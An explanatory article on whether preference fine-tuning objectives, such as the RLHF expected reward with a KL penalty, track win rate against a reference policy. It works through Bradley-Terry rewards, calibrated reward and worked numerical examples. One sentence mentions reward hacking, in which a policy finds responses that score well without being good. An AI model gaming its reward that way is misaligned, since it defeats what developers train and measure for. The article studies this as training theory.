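# Whether alignment training objectives track win rate against a reference policy

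## What are win rate, the reference policy and the training objective?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text, collect judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better, and adjust the model to give more answers like the better ones. They do this by changing the model's parameters in small steps to raise a number called the training objective, or to lower it if it is a loss. After training, they usually report a different number, the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to that of a fixed comparison model.

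The training objective and the win rate don't necessarily improve together. A better value of the objective may guarantee a higher win rate, only something about how far the model has drifted from its starting point, or neither. Much of the answer can be worked out from the definitions without training a model, so the definitions have to be exact.

### Preference data

A preference dataset is a list of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that the judge preferred. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI built a dataset of 64,832 comparisons from Reddit posts. Each prompt was a post, the responses were two short summaries of it, and a hired labeller picked the better one. For a post by a young man nervous about a date at the beach, one model's summary left out that this was his first ever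 date, while another model's summary included that and added that he would cycle there.

People disagree about choices like these. In the same project, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Theorists therefore treat a preference as a probability. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, model each label as a weighted coin toss. The weight, written P(y beats z), is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response z for the given prompt. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, also assume antisymmetry, meaning that P(y beats z) = 1 − P(z beats y), so any response scores 0.5 against itself.

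### The reference policy and the anchor

Researchers call a language model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a policy is a probability distribution over possible responses. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the policy that training starts from, and "how far the model has moved" means how far it has moved from that copy. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the reference is typically a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning, which is training to imitate example answers.

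The anchor is the policy whose responses the judge compares with those of the tuned model. It can be the reference policy, but it doesn't have to be. Stiennon and colleagues measured distance from their supervised model but judged quality against summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, which the project confusingly called "reference summaries". Their tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of those comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. Neither figure is a win rate against the policy that the tuned model started from. In AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat models, the anchor is a strong outside model such as GPT-4.

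Papers also differ on which policy generated the responses in the dataset. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) assumes that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the reference policy. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes the policy that generates the pairs from the reference policy. In the simplest case, the reference policy fills all these roles, and "win rate" with no opponent named means win rate against the reference policy.

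### Win rate as an average

With these pieces the win rate of a policy π is

W(π) = E[ P(y beats z | x) ],

where E stands for an average, x is a random prompt, y is a random response from π, and z is an independent random response from the anchor. For a single prompt the recipe goes like this. Take a pair of responses, multiply the policy's probability of y by the anchor's probability of z and by P(y beats z), and add up the products over all pairs. Then average the totals over prompts.

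Nobody can compute that sum for a real language model because there are too many possible responses, but it is easy to estimate. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) notes that one response from each model and one comparison give an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average. An evaluator therefore samples an answer from each model on a few hundred prompts, has the judge compare each pair, and counts the wins, with a tie as half a win.

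The reference policy's win rate against itself is exactly 0.5, whatever the preferences are. If y and z both come from the reference, the pairs (y, z) and (z, y) are equally likely, so W(reference), the average of P(y beats z), equals the average of P(z beats y). By antisymmetry, that second average is 1 − W(reference). So W(reference) = 1 − W(reference), which gives W(reference) = 0.5. A win rate above 0.5 is therefore an improvement on the starting point, and a win rate below 0.5 is a loss.

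A win rate depends on the judge and the counting method as well as the model. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), the tuned model beat the base model in 82.0% of individual human judgements on a test set of held-out principles, with ties counted as half a win. When an Opus model judged the same comparisons, the win rate was 97.5%. The human win rate rose to 100% when each comparison was counted once, by its most common verdict. This count includes only comparisons with at least two annotators and a single most common verdict, which may explain part of the increase. The rest comes from rounding, because a majority rule counts a response as a full win whether 60% or 95% of people prefer it.

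Theory has a gentler version of the same idea, the h-win rate. Pass each preference probability through a function h before averaging:

W_h(π) = E[ h( P(y beats z | x) ) ].

The function h must be strictly increasing, so different probabilities always get different values. If h leaves every probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. Azar and colleagues pay special attention to the log-odds, h(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near its ends. An increase from 0.90 to 0.99 is a gain of 2.40 in log-odds, while an equal increase from 0.50 to 0.59 is a gain of only 0.36. Log-odds therefore put more weight than the ordinary win rate on turning likely wins into near-certain ones.

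*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that only a form of win rate respects both which responses people prefer and how common the prompts and responses are in the data. Its argument for win rate therefore depends on accepting both requirements. The proof does not determine which anchor policy a given user should compare a model against, and Munos and colleagues seek something harder, a policy that wins at least half the time against every opponent.

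### Rewards and the Bradley-Terry model

Nothing so far assigns a score to an individual response. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) states that estimating a win rate requires the pairwise preference probabilities, but not a theory of where they come from. Most training methods do use such a theory, nearly always the Bradley-Terry model.

The model supposes that every response has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that a response's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it is common to write each strength as the exponential of an unbounded score. That score is the reward r. The probability then depends only on the difference in rewards:

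P(y beats z) = σ( r(y) − r(z) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward difference of zero into 0.5 and a large positive difference into just under 1. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Developers fit a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, by choosing the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable.

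In a small example, one prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. A judge prefers a to b with probability 0.9 and b to c with probability 0.6. The odds are therefore 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so if c has strength 1, b has strength 1.5 and a has strength 9 × 1.5 = 13.5. These strengths also fix the remaining probability, P(a beats c) = 13.5 / 14.5, or about 0.931. Each response's reward is the natural logarithm of its strength, which gives 2.603 for a, 0.405 for b and 0 for c.

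The reference policy gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. It seldom produces the best response, which is the usual situation before preference training. To find how a fares against the reference, weight its chance against each possible opponent by how often that opponent turns up:

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.931 = 0.872.

The same sum for b is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.500, and for c it is 0.1 × 0.069 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.407.

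| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Chance against a | Chance against b | Chance against c | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 2.603 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.872 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.407 |

A policy's win rate on this prompt is the average of the entries in the last column, weighted by the policy's own probabilities. For the reference this gives 0.1 × 0.872 + 0.5 × 0.500 + 0.4 × 0.407 = 0.5, as it must. The highest possible win rate is 0.872, which a policy gets by answering a every time. It cannot reach 1, because the reference sometimes answers a too and people sometimes prefer b or c to a.

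Sriraman and Block (2026) count wins differently in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They award a full win to the response with the higher true reward, however small the margin, and half a win for equal rewards. Under this convention, a policy that always answers a would score 0.95. A win rate computed under one convention can't be used to check a theorem about the other.

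### Expected reward, KL divergence and the RLHF objective

The simplest training objective is expected reward, which is the average of r over prompts and the policy's own responses. In the example, the reference policy's expected reward is 0.1 × 2.603 + 0.5 × 0.405 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.463.

Sriraman and Block are wary of measuring models by expected reward, which they call "a somewhat artificial construct", because pairwise labels record only which of two responses someone preferred, and nobody observes a true reward. This objection doesn't apply when rewards are binary, as when an answer to a sum is either right or wrong. Expected reward then equals their win rate up to a constant factor, which is not the case for open-ended writing.

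In practice developers seldom maximise expected reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference, and the usual measure of distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler). It rests on the density ratio, which is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference's probability of the same response. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over responses from the policy:

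KL(π ‖ ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π.

Suppose training moves the example's policy from (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The density ratio is 2 for a, 1 for b and 0.75 for c, and the logarithms are 0.693, 0 and −0.288. Their average, weighted by the new probabilities, is the divergence, 0.052. A single log-ratio can be negative, as c's is, but the divergence is never below zero, and it is zero only when the policies are identical. A training program can estimate the divergence from the responses it already samples. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes the log-ratio of each sampled response as the quantity that implements the penalty.

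Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, combines the two parts. Its standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ ref).

The number β (beta) is the weight of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, since a reward model's scores for unfamiliar text are unreliable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) connects the second reason to reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score well without being good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the penalty discourages the policy from raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy.

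The shifted policy in the example has an expected reward of 0.723 and a win rate of 0.547. With β = 1, its RLHF objective is 0.723 − 0.052 = 0.671, compared with 0.463 for the reference, whose penalty is zero. Its objective and win rate are therefore both higher than the reference's. The policy that always answers a has the highest possible win rate, but its objective is lower than the untrained reference's. Its expected reward is 2.603, but its density ratio on a is 10, so its divergence is log 10, or 2.303, and its objective is only 0.300. With β = 0.1, its objective would be 2.372, far above the reference's. One can therefore infer little about win rate from an objective value without knowing what kind of guarantee the objective carries.

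### Correspondence and consistency

Zhang and Ranganath distinguish the guarantees that an objective might offer, the strongest of which is win-rate correspondence. An objective has this property if there is a fixed, strictly increasing function h such that, for every pair of policies, the one that does better on the objective also has the higher h-win rate. Doing better means a higher value for RLHF and a lower value for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO has no separate reward model and fits the policy to the labelled pairs by minimizing a classification loss.

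Win-rate consistency is a weaker condition. It requires only that the policy with the best possible value of the objective also has the highest possible h-win rate, regardless of the objective's values for other policies. In the example, an objective is consistent if its optimal policy always answers a.

A consistent objective can improve during training while the win rate falls, as an artificial example shows. Suppose the objective is the policy's probability of answering a. Its maximum is 1, at the policy that always answers a, so the objective is consistent. A policy that gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.11, 0 and 0.89 improves the objective from the reference's 0.10 to 0.11. But its win rate is 0.458, down from 0.500, because it has also replaced all its b answers with c, a change the objective does not measure.

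In the other direction, correspondence almost guarantees that an objective's optimum has the highest h-win rate. If another policy had a higher h-win rate, moving from that policy to the optimum would improve the objective and lower the h-win rate, which correspondence forbids. The only exception is a tie, where the objective gives the same value to policies with different h-win rates. Its optimum could then be a policy without the highest h-win rate.

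Correspondence is the more useful property in practice, because training may never reach the optimal policy. Developers stop after a set number of steps or when the money runs out. They compare saved versions of the model, or runs with different settings, and keep the one with the better objective value. These decisions assume that, of two imperfect policies, the one with the better objective value also has the higher win rate, and only correspondence supports that assumption. Consistency helps only if training reaches the optimum, which requires a model flexible enough to represent the best policy and an optimiser good enough to find it. Even if a run ends very close to the optimal objective value, consistency alone guarantees nothing about its win rate.

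An objective with a distance penalty cannot be expected to have plain correspondence, since it rewards staying close to the reference policy as well as winning against it. Such an objective may still have a weaker property, regularised correspondence, which means that any improvement in the objective raises the h-win rate, lowers the divergence from the reference, or does both. Zhang and Ranganath call this decrease in divergence an improvement.

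Regularised correspondence can be a weak guarantee. With β = 1, moving from the policy that always answers *a* back to the untrained reference raises the RLHF objective from 0.300 to 0.463, even though the win rate drops from 0.872 to 0.500. The move satisfies regularised correspondence only because the divergence also drops, from 2.303 to zero. Someone who knows only the two objective values cannot tell whether the objective rose because the win rate improved or because the divergence fell.

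All these properties also assume that the rewards in the objective and the preferences in the win rate reflect the same judge. If a developer trains on a reward model fitted to one group of labellers and then evaluates with a different judge, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the objective has full correspondence.

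## Does a higher expected reward mean a higher win rate?

Without the distance penalty, the RLHF objective is expected reward alone. Raising expected reward doesn't always raise the win rate, even if the reward model describes people's preferences perfectly. Expected reward is a kind of win rate measured in log-odds, and a policy can gain in log-odds while winning fewer comparisons.

### Which evaluations respect the data

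Zhang and Ranganath base their case for win rate on their Proposition 3.3. Under this proposition, any rule for scoring a policy against an anchor must be an h-win rate for some strictly increasing function h if the rule meets two conditions.

One condition concerns preferences. If there is a single prompt, the policy always answers y, and the anchor always answers z, then the score must depend only on P(y beats z) and must increase whenever that probability increases.

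The other condition is that the score must weight each prompt and response by its prevalence, meaning how often it occurs. If a policy answers y 30% of the time and y′ 70% of the time, its score must be 0.3 times the score of a policy that always answers y plus 0.7 times the score of one that always answers y′. Scores must average in the same way over prompts and over the anchor's responses.

The proof starts from the preference condition, which implies that a policy that always responds with y scores h(P(y beats z)) against an anchor that always responds with z, for some strictly increasing h. Every policy and every anchor is a mixture of policies that always give one response. The prevalence condition therefore implies that the overall score is the average of h(P(y beats z)), which is the definition of an h-win rate.

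The prevalence condition already requires scores to average, so the proposition can't justify averaging to anyone who doubts it. It shows that once someone accepts averaging, the only thing left to choose is h. That still excludes many objectives. One is the log-probability that a policy gives to the preferred responses in a dataset, which fails because the logarithm of a mixture isn't the mixture of the logarithms. Another is the earlier toy objective, the probability of answering a, which averages correctly but gives b and c the same score although people prefer b to c.

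Averaging suits a chatbot that gives each user one answer, but it is harder to defend for a system that samples several answers and picks among them. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies models deployed with best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. It also studies worst-of-N as a model of jailbreaking, since an attacker who keeps retrying a harmful request needs only one bad answer.

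A small example shows how these procedures break the prevalence condition. Suppose the reference always gives a middling answer, and the better answer always gets a full win. A policy that always gives a good answer scores 1 and one that always gives a bad answer scores 0, so a policy that is good half the time should score 0.5. With best-of-2, that policy produces a good answer unless both draws are bad, so it scores 0.75. With worst-of-2, it scores 0.25.

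One can defend Proposition 3.3 by treating the whole deployed system, including the selection step, as the policy under evaluation. The best-of-2 score is then an ordinary average over the responses that users receive. This defense works, but the average is no longer taken over the probabilities that training adjusts.

### Expected reward is a win rate in log-odds

Expected reward looks like a different kind of quantity from a win rate, because it doesn't mention an opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry model the opponent turns out to matter only as a constant. The log-odds function, also called the logit, undoes the logistic function, so

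logit P(y beats z) = r(y) − r(z).

Azar and colleagues average this over the anchor's responses z and get the reward of y minus a constant, the anchor's mean reward. Averaging again, over the policy's own responses, gives

W_logit(π) = E[r under π] − E[r under the anchor].

In the three-response example, the reference has an expected reward of 0.463 and the policy that always answers a has one of 2.603, a difference of 2.140. The logit win rate, computed directly from a's log-odds of beating a, b and c, is 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 2.197 + 0.4 × 2.603, which is also 2.140.

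The anchor's mean reward doesn't depend on the policy, so any increase in expected reward raises the logit win rate by the same amount. Maximising reward without a penalty therefore has full win-rate correspondence when h is the logit. The percentage that developers report uses the identity function for h instead, and correspondence for one h doesn't imply correspondence for another.

The equation requires the Bradley-Terry model to hold and every preference probability to be strictly between 0 and 1. If everyone prefers y to z, the log-odds are infinite and so is the reward gap. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, but these offsets cancel when one policy's expected reward is subtracted from the other's, as long as both policies are given the same mix of prompts.

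### More reward, fewer wins

Suppose the reference always earns a reward of 0. Policy A always earns 1. Policy B earns 10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise.

| Policy | Rewards | Expected reward | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | always 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A | always 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| B | 10 with probability 0.2, otherwise −1 | 1.2 | 0.415 |

A wins with probability σ(1), or 0.731. B's excellent answers win with probability σ(10), or 0.99995, and its other answers win with probability σ(−1), or 0.269, so its overall win rate is 0.2 × 0.99995 + 0.8 × 0.269 = 0.415. B has the highest expected reward of the three policies but the lowest win rate, so training from the reference to B would improve the objective and produce a model that loses most of its comparisons.

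This happens because the chance of winning a comparison can't exceed 1, however high the reward. Raising a response's reward from 1 to 10 adds 0.269 to its chance of winning, while lowering it from 1 to −1 subtracts 0.462. If B's best answers had a reward of 1,000 instead of 10, its expected reward would be 199.2, but its win rate would still be 0.415.

A reward of 10 is extreme, since it means odds of about 22,000 to 1 of beating the reference. But expected reward and win rate can rank policies differently at ordinary rewards too. A policy that earns 4 with probability 0.45 and −1 otherwise has an expected reward of 1.25 and a win rate of 0.590. It beats the reference more often than not, but its win rate is well below A's.

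The same thing can happen across prompts. If B earns 10 on a fifth of all prompts and −1 on the others, the arithmetic is the same. In practice, the model would get much better on requests it already handled well and slightly worse on most others.

### When the two measures agree

Expected reward and win rate can't rank two policies in opposite orders if, for every threshold t, one policy is at least as likely as the other to earn a reward of t or more. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance.

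To see why this works, we can rank each policy's responses by reward and pair those of equal rank, so that the median response of one policy is paired with the median response of the other. Under dominance, the better policy's response has at least as high a reward in every pair. A response's chance of beating the anchor rises with its reward, so the better policy's response also has at least as high a chance of beating it. Averaged over all pairs, the better policy therefore has at least as high an expected reward and win rate. The argument uses only the order of the rewards and works for any increasing h.

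The shifted policy from the three-response example dominates the reference because it only moves a tenth of the probability from c, the worst response, to a, the best. Its expected reward and win rate are both higher than the reference's as a result. Neither policy A nor policy B dominates the other, because B is more likely to earn 10 and A is more likely to earn at least 0. With several prompts, dominance has to hold on each one, because a reward of 2 may not mean the same thing on different prompts.

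The measures also agree on the best policy. Zhang and Ranganath prove in Proposition 4.1 that, under Bradley-Terry and without a penalty, the same policy maximises every h-win rate. For each prompt, the response with the highest reward has the best chance against every possible z, because P(y beats z) increases with r(y) − r(z). It still ranks first after applying an increasing h to these chances and averaging over z. A policy that always gives this response therefore maximises the h-win rate for every h, including the logit, which corresponds to expected reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them does equally well.

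In the previous section's terms, expected reward is consistent with the ordinary win rate but doesn't correspond to it. The guarantee at the optimum also fails easily. If a model could represent only policies A and B, maximizing expected reward would select B, even though A has the higher win rate. When preferences are cyclic, no reward describes them, and there may be no response that does best against every z.

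### Calibrated reward

There is a simple way to make the objective match the reported percentage, which is to change the reward. The calibrated reward of a response is its average probability of beating a response from the reference policy:

C(x, y) = E[ P(y beats z | x) ], with z drawn from the reference.

A policy's average calibrated reward is, by definition, its win rate. In the three-response example, the calibrated rewards are the last column of the earlier table. Maximising their average without a penalty is the same as maximising the ordinary win rate, with no change of scale. Azar and colleagues had already proposed this quantity as a reward, and Balashankar and colleagues made calculating it a separate step before reinforcement learning.

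Their version gives a full win to the response with the higher reward, as Sriraman and Block do, so a response's calibrated reward is roughly its percentile among the reference's own responses. Here a scores 0.95, b scores 0.65 and c scores 0.20. Stretching the reward scale doesn't change these percentiles as long as the order stays the same, so B's jackpot has the same calibrated reward whether its raw reward is 10 or 1,000.

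Estimating a percentile takes some extra computation. For each training prompt, Balashankar and colleagues draw K responses from the reference, score them with the reward model and count how many a new response would beat. With K = 100, the number they use, their bound gives a 95% probability that no response's estimate on a given prompt is off by more than 0.136. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same percentile in an objective for the best of k samples, and also estimates it from a fixed bank of reference responses.

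Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and summarisation data with Google's PaLM-2 models and kept a KL penalty. For a given distance from the reference, calibrated reward gave better win rates than the comparison methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same on summaries. They judged wins with a larger reward model that matched human labels about 77% of the time.

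These results are weak evidence that the improvement came from matching the objective to the win rate. Calibrated reward beat IPO, the method of Azar and colleagues, among other methods. In theory, IPO has the same optimal policy, so the gain over it must come from how the training works in practice. The researchers attribute the gain to percentiles being robust to errors in the reward model.

Whole-win counting can also rank policies differently from the Bradley-Terry win rate. Suppose again that the reference always earns 0. A policy that always earns 0.1 wins every comparison on the whole-win count, while one that earns 10 nine times in ten and −0.1 otherwise wins only 90%. Bradley-Terry probabilities reverse the order, with a win rate of 0.525 for the first policy and 0.947 for the second. The whole-win count treats a narrow win the same as a large one, and few people would want to deploy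 the policy it favours here.

### Should strength of preference count?

Defenders of expected reward can say that policy B is better than A, and that the win rate does not show this because it does not measure how good B's best answers are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, take average utility (the average benefit to users) as the goal. They point out that a plain vote looks the same whether the voter cares deeply or is choosing between options they like equally.

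Bradley-Terry choices contain more information than that, because people choose less consistently when they care less. If one person judged the same pairs repeatedly, we could recover their utilities, up to a constant, from how often they chose each option. Expected reward would then be the right thing to maximise, and applying a function that flattens out near 1 to the probabilities would lose information.

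Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that Bradley-Terry rewards are not necessarily utilities. They imagine two responses that beat a good reference answer with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but the raw rewards differ by 2.3. With a KL penalty of weight 1, that gap makes the optimal policy multiply the probability of the better response, relative to the other, by about 10.

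Their objection has merit because a reward measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, which is a poor guide to how much they benefit from the better answer. For example, nearly everyone prefers a text without a spelling mistake to the same text with one, so the reward gap is large even though the reader gains very little from the correction.

Wang and colleagues replace the reward with log σ(r(y) − r(y_ref)), where y_ref is a fixed response that is already good enough. This is the logarithm of the chance of beating y_ref, so its average is also an h-win rate, with h = log and an anchor that always answers y_ref. The new reward still falls in proportion to how bad an answer is, but it levels off once an answer is better than y_ref. In their example, the factor of 10 falls to 1.01. If y_ref earns 0, policy A does better than policy B on this scale, averaging −0.31 against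 −1.05.

In training runs, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the untransformed reward at the same distance from the starting model. For helpfulness, one of the two tests counted a win when a response beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses. This test favours the transformed reward, because the transformation used the same percentile as y_ref. In the other test, a prompted PaLM 2 model compared responses with random samples from the starting model, and win rates also improved.

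There is also a practical difficulty, because a single choice records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) agree that strength matters for decisions under uncertainty, but note that it is hard to infer from choices alone when labellers see each comparison only once, as is typical in large-scale RLHF. Telling odds of 1,000 to 1 from odds of 22,000 to 1 would take thousands of judgements of the same pair. A reward model trained on single judgements can reach a figure like B's 10 only by extrapolating. Kaufmann and colleagues look for strength in other signals, such as how long a labeller took to decide, but these are also noisy.

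The problem is worse when the comparisons come from people with different preferences. In Gölz and colleagues' model, each user has utilities between 0 and 1, and a sharpness number sets how consistently users pick the answer with higher utility for them. They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can always find the policy with the best average utility, however many users take part. With a sharpness of 5, their bound implies that for every method there is some population in which the method achieves less than 40% of the best possible average utility.

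Expected reward and win rate can both favour the answer with lower average utility. Suppose 70% of users get a utility of 0.3 from answer y and 0.1 from answer z, while the other 30% get 0 from y and 1 from z. Average utility is 0.21 for y and 0.37 for z. With a sharpness of 5, the larger group picks y 73.1% of the time and the smaller group picks it 0.7% of the time, so y wins 51.4% of the pooled comparisons. Expected reward also favours y, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gives y a reward 0.055 higher than z. Neither measure reflects how strongly the smaller group prefers z.

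## What does a KL penalty guarantee about win rate and distance from the reference?

With a KL penalty, a better objective value no longer guarantees a higher h-win rate. But the penalty gives the objective a single best policy with a simple formula, and this policy has guarantees that other policies lack.

### Regularised correspondence

The penalised objectives in this section all have the form

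J_h(π) = W_h(π) − β · KL(π ‖ ref), with β greater than zero.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) compare two objectives with a KL penalty in *Faster WIND*. The first is the RLHF objective, which under Bradley-Terry equals the penalised logit win rate plus a constant. The second uses the ordinary win rate against the reference, which they consider closer to what common benchmarks report.

Suppose policy π has a higher value than policy π′. Rearranging J_h(π) > J_h(π′) gives

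W_h(π) − W_h(π′) > β · [ KL(π ‖ ref) − KL(π′ ‖ ref) ].

If π's divergence from the reference is at least as high as π′'s, the right-hand side is zero or more, so π has the higher h-win rate. Otherwise, π has the lower divergence. Every improvement therefore raises the h-win rate, lowers the divergence or does both. This property is regularised correspondence, which Zhang and Ranganath attribute to penalised win-rate objectives in general.

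The inequality shows that β is the change in h-win rate that offsets a change of 1 in divergence. A policy whose divergence rises by 1 must gain more than β in h-win rate to improve the objective, while a policy whose divergence falls by 1 can lose almost β and still improve it. With the ordinary win rate and β = 0.1, the objective could therefore improve even if win rate fell by nearly ten percentage points for each unit of reduction in divergence. Developers can distinguish these cases by recording win rate and divergence separately during training.

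### Comparing a policy with the reference

The guarantee is stronger when the comparison is with the reference itself, whose divergence is zero. If π scores above the reference, then

W_h(π) − W_h(ref) > β · KL(π ‖ ref).

A policy whose score differs from the reference's can't be identical to the reference, so its divergence is positive. If the policy scores higher, its h-win rate exceeds the reference's by more than β times that divergence.

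For the ordinary win rate, this means W(π) > 0.5 + β · KL(π ‖ ref). Since a win rate can't exceed 1, the divergence must be below 0.5/β. If β = 0.1, a policy with a divergence of 5 or more can't score above the reference.

Expected reward has no fixed maximum, but it usually can't rise far without a large divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that if rewards have sub-Gaussian tails, the gain in expected reward is at most σ · √(2 · KL), whatever the training algorithm. Sub-Gaussian tails mean roughly that extreme rewards are no more common among the reference's responses than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To score above the reference on the KL-penalized objective, a policy must gain more than β · KL in expected reward, so its divergence must be below 2σ²/β². With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the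 divergence must be below 8 and the gain below 4.

For the RLHF objective, the guaranteed gain is in expected reward, which doesn't ensure that the policy wins more comparisons.

### The optimal policy

Write s(x, y) for the score that the objective averages, which is the reward in RLHF and the calibrated reward when the objective uses the ordinary win rate. The optimal policy for each prompt is

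π*(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp( s(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the reference policy's average of exp(s/β), makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called an exponential tilt of the reference. It multiplies the probability of high-scoring responses and shrinks that of low-scoring ones, more sharply when β is small. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because Z absorbs it.

To prove that this policy is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the score:

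s(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Now substitute this into the objective for one prompt, which is the average of s minus β times the average of log(π/ref), both over responses from π. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. The remaining divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the full objective averages a separate objective for each prompt. The best overall policy therefore uses the best distribution on every prompt.

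The same equation shows that a policy's shortfall from the best possible value of a KL-penalised objective is exactly β times its divergence from π*. Both *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) prove this. Improving the objective therefore always brings the policy closer to π* by this measure, but it raises the win rate only if policies closer to π* win more often.

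In the three-response example, with reward as the score, each response's strength is the exponential of its reward: 13.5 for a, 1.5 for b and 1 for c. For β = 1, multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 1.35, 0.75 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum, 2.5, gives the optimal policy (0.54, 0.30, 0.16). For β = 0.5, squaring the strengths before multiplying gives the optimal policy (0.923, 0.057, 0.020).

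| Policy | a | b | c | Expected reward | Win rate | KL | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.463 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| Optimum for β = 2 | 0.266 | 0.444 | 0.290 | 0.873 | 0.572 | 0.115 | 0.758 | 0.816 |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.540 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 1.527 | 0.686 | 0.611 | 0.916 | 1.222 |
| Optimum for β = 0.5 | 0.923 | 0.057 | 0.020 | 2.425 | 0.842 | 1.866 | 0.558 | 1.492 |
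| Always a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.603 | 0.872 | 2.303 | 0.300 | 1.451 |

Suppose a developer trains with β = 1 and the policy moves from the optimum for β = 0.5 to the optimum for β = 1. The objective rises from 0.56 to 0.92, but the win rate falls from 0.842 to 0.686. Regularised correspondence still holds because the divergence from the reference falls from 1.87 to 0.611. If the objective used β = 0.5 instead, the same move would lower it from 1.49 to 1.22.

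*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that an algorithm learning by trial and error can keep its total shortfall on the penalised objective very small without doing as well as possible on plain reward. The two goals nearly coincide only when the penalty is weak.

The same β can constrain the policy more strongly with calibrated reward than with ordinary reward, because calibrated rewards lie between 0 and 1 while ordinary rewards can have a much wider range. In the example, with β = 1, the optimal policy has a win rate of 0.520 with calibrated reward and 0.686 with ordinary reward.

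### The best result at a given distance

The optimal policy doesn't have the highest possible h-win rate, but no policy at the same distance from the reference or closer can beat it. To see why, take any policy π whose divergence is no larger than that of π*. Since π* is optimal, J_h(π) ≤ J_h(π*), and rearranging gives

W_h(π) ≤ W_h(π*) − β · [ KL(π* ‖ ref) − KL(π ‖ ref) ].

The bracket is zero or positive, so W_h(π) can't exceed W_h(π*). Zhang and Ranganath call this regularised win-rate consistency.

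Instead of choosing β, a developer could set a limit on the divergence and maximise expected reward within it. Gölz and colleagues show that, conversely, a policy that solves this problem also solves the penalised problem for some weight, which may be zero or infinite. Choosing a penalty and choosing a limit therefore both select from the same family of tilted policies. For penalised training against a changing opponent, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* likewise compares the result only with policies that stay within the same distance.

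The guarantee applies to the h in the objective. The RLHF optimum has the highest expected reward for its distance from the reference, but another policy at that distance could have a higher ordinary win rate. In the three-response example, tilting by calibrated reward to the same divergence of 0.611 raises the win rate by only about 0.0002.

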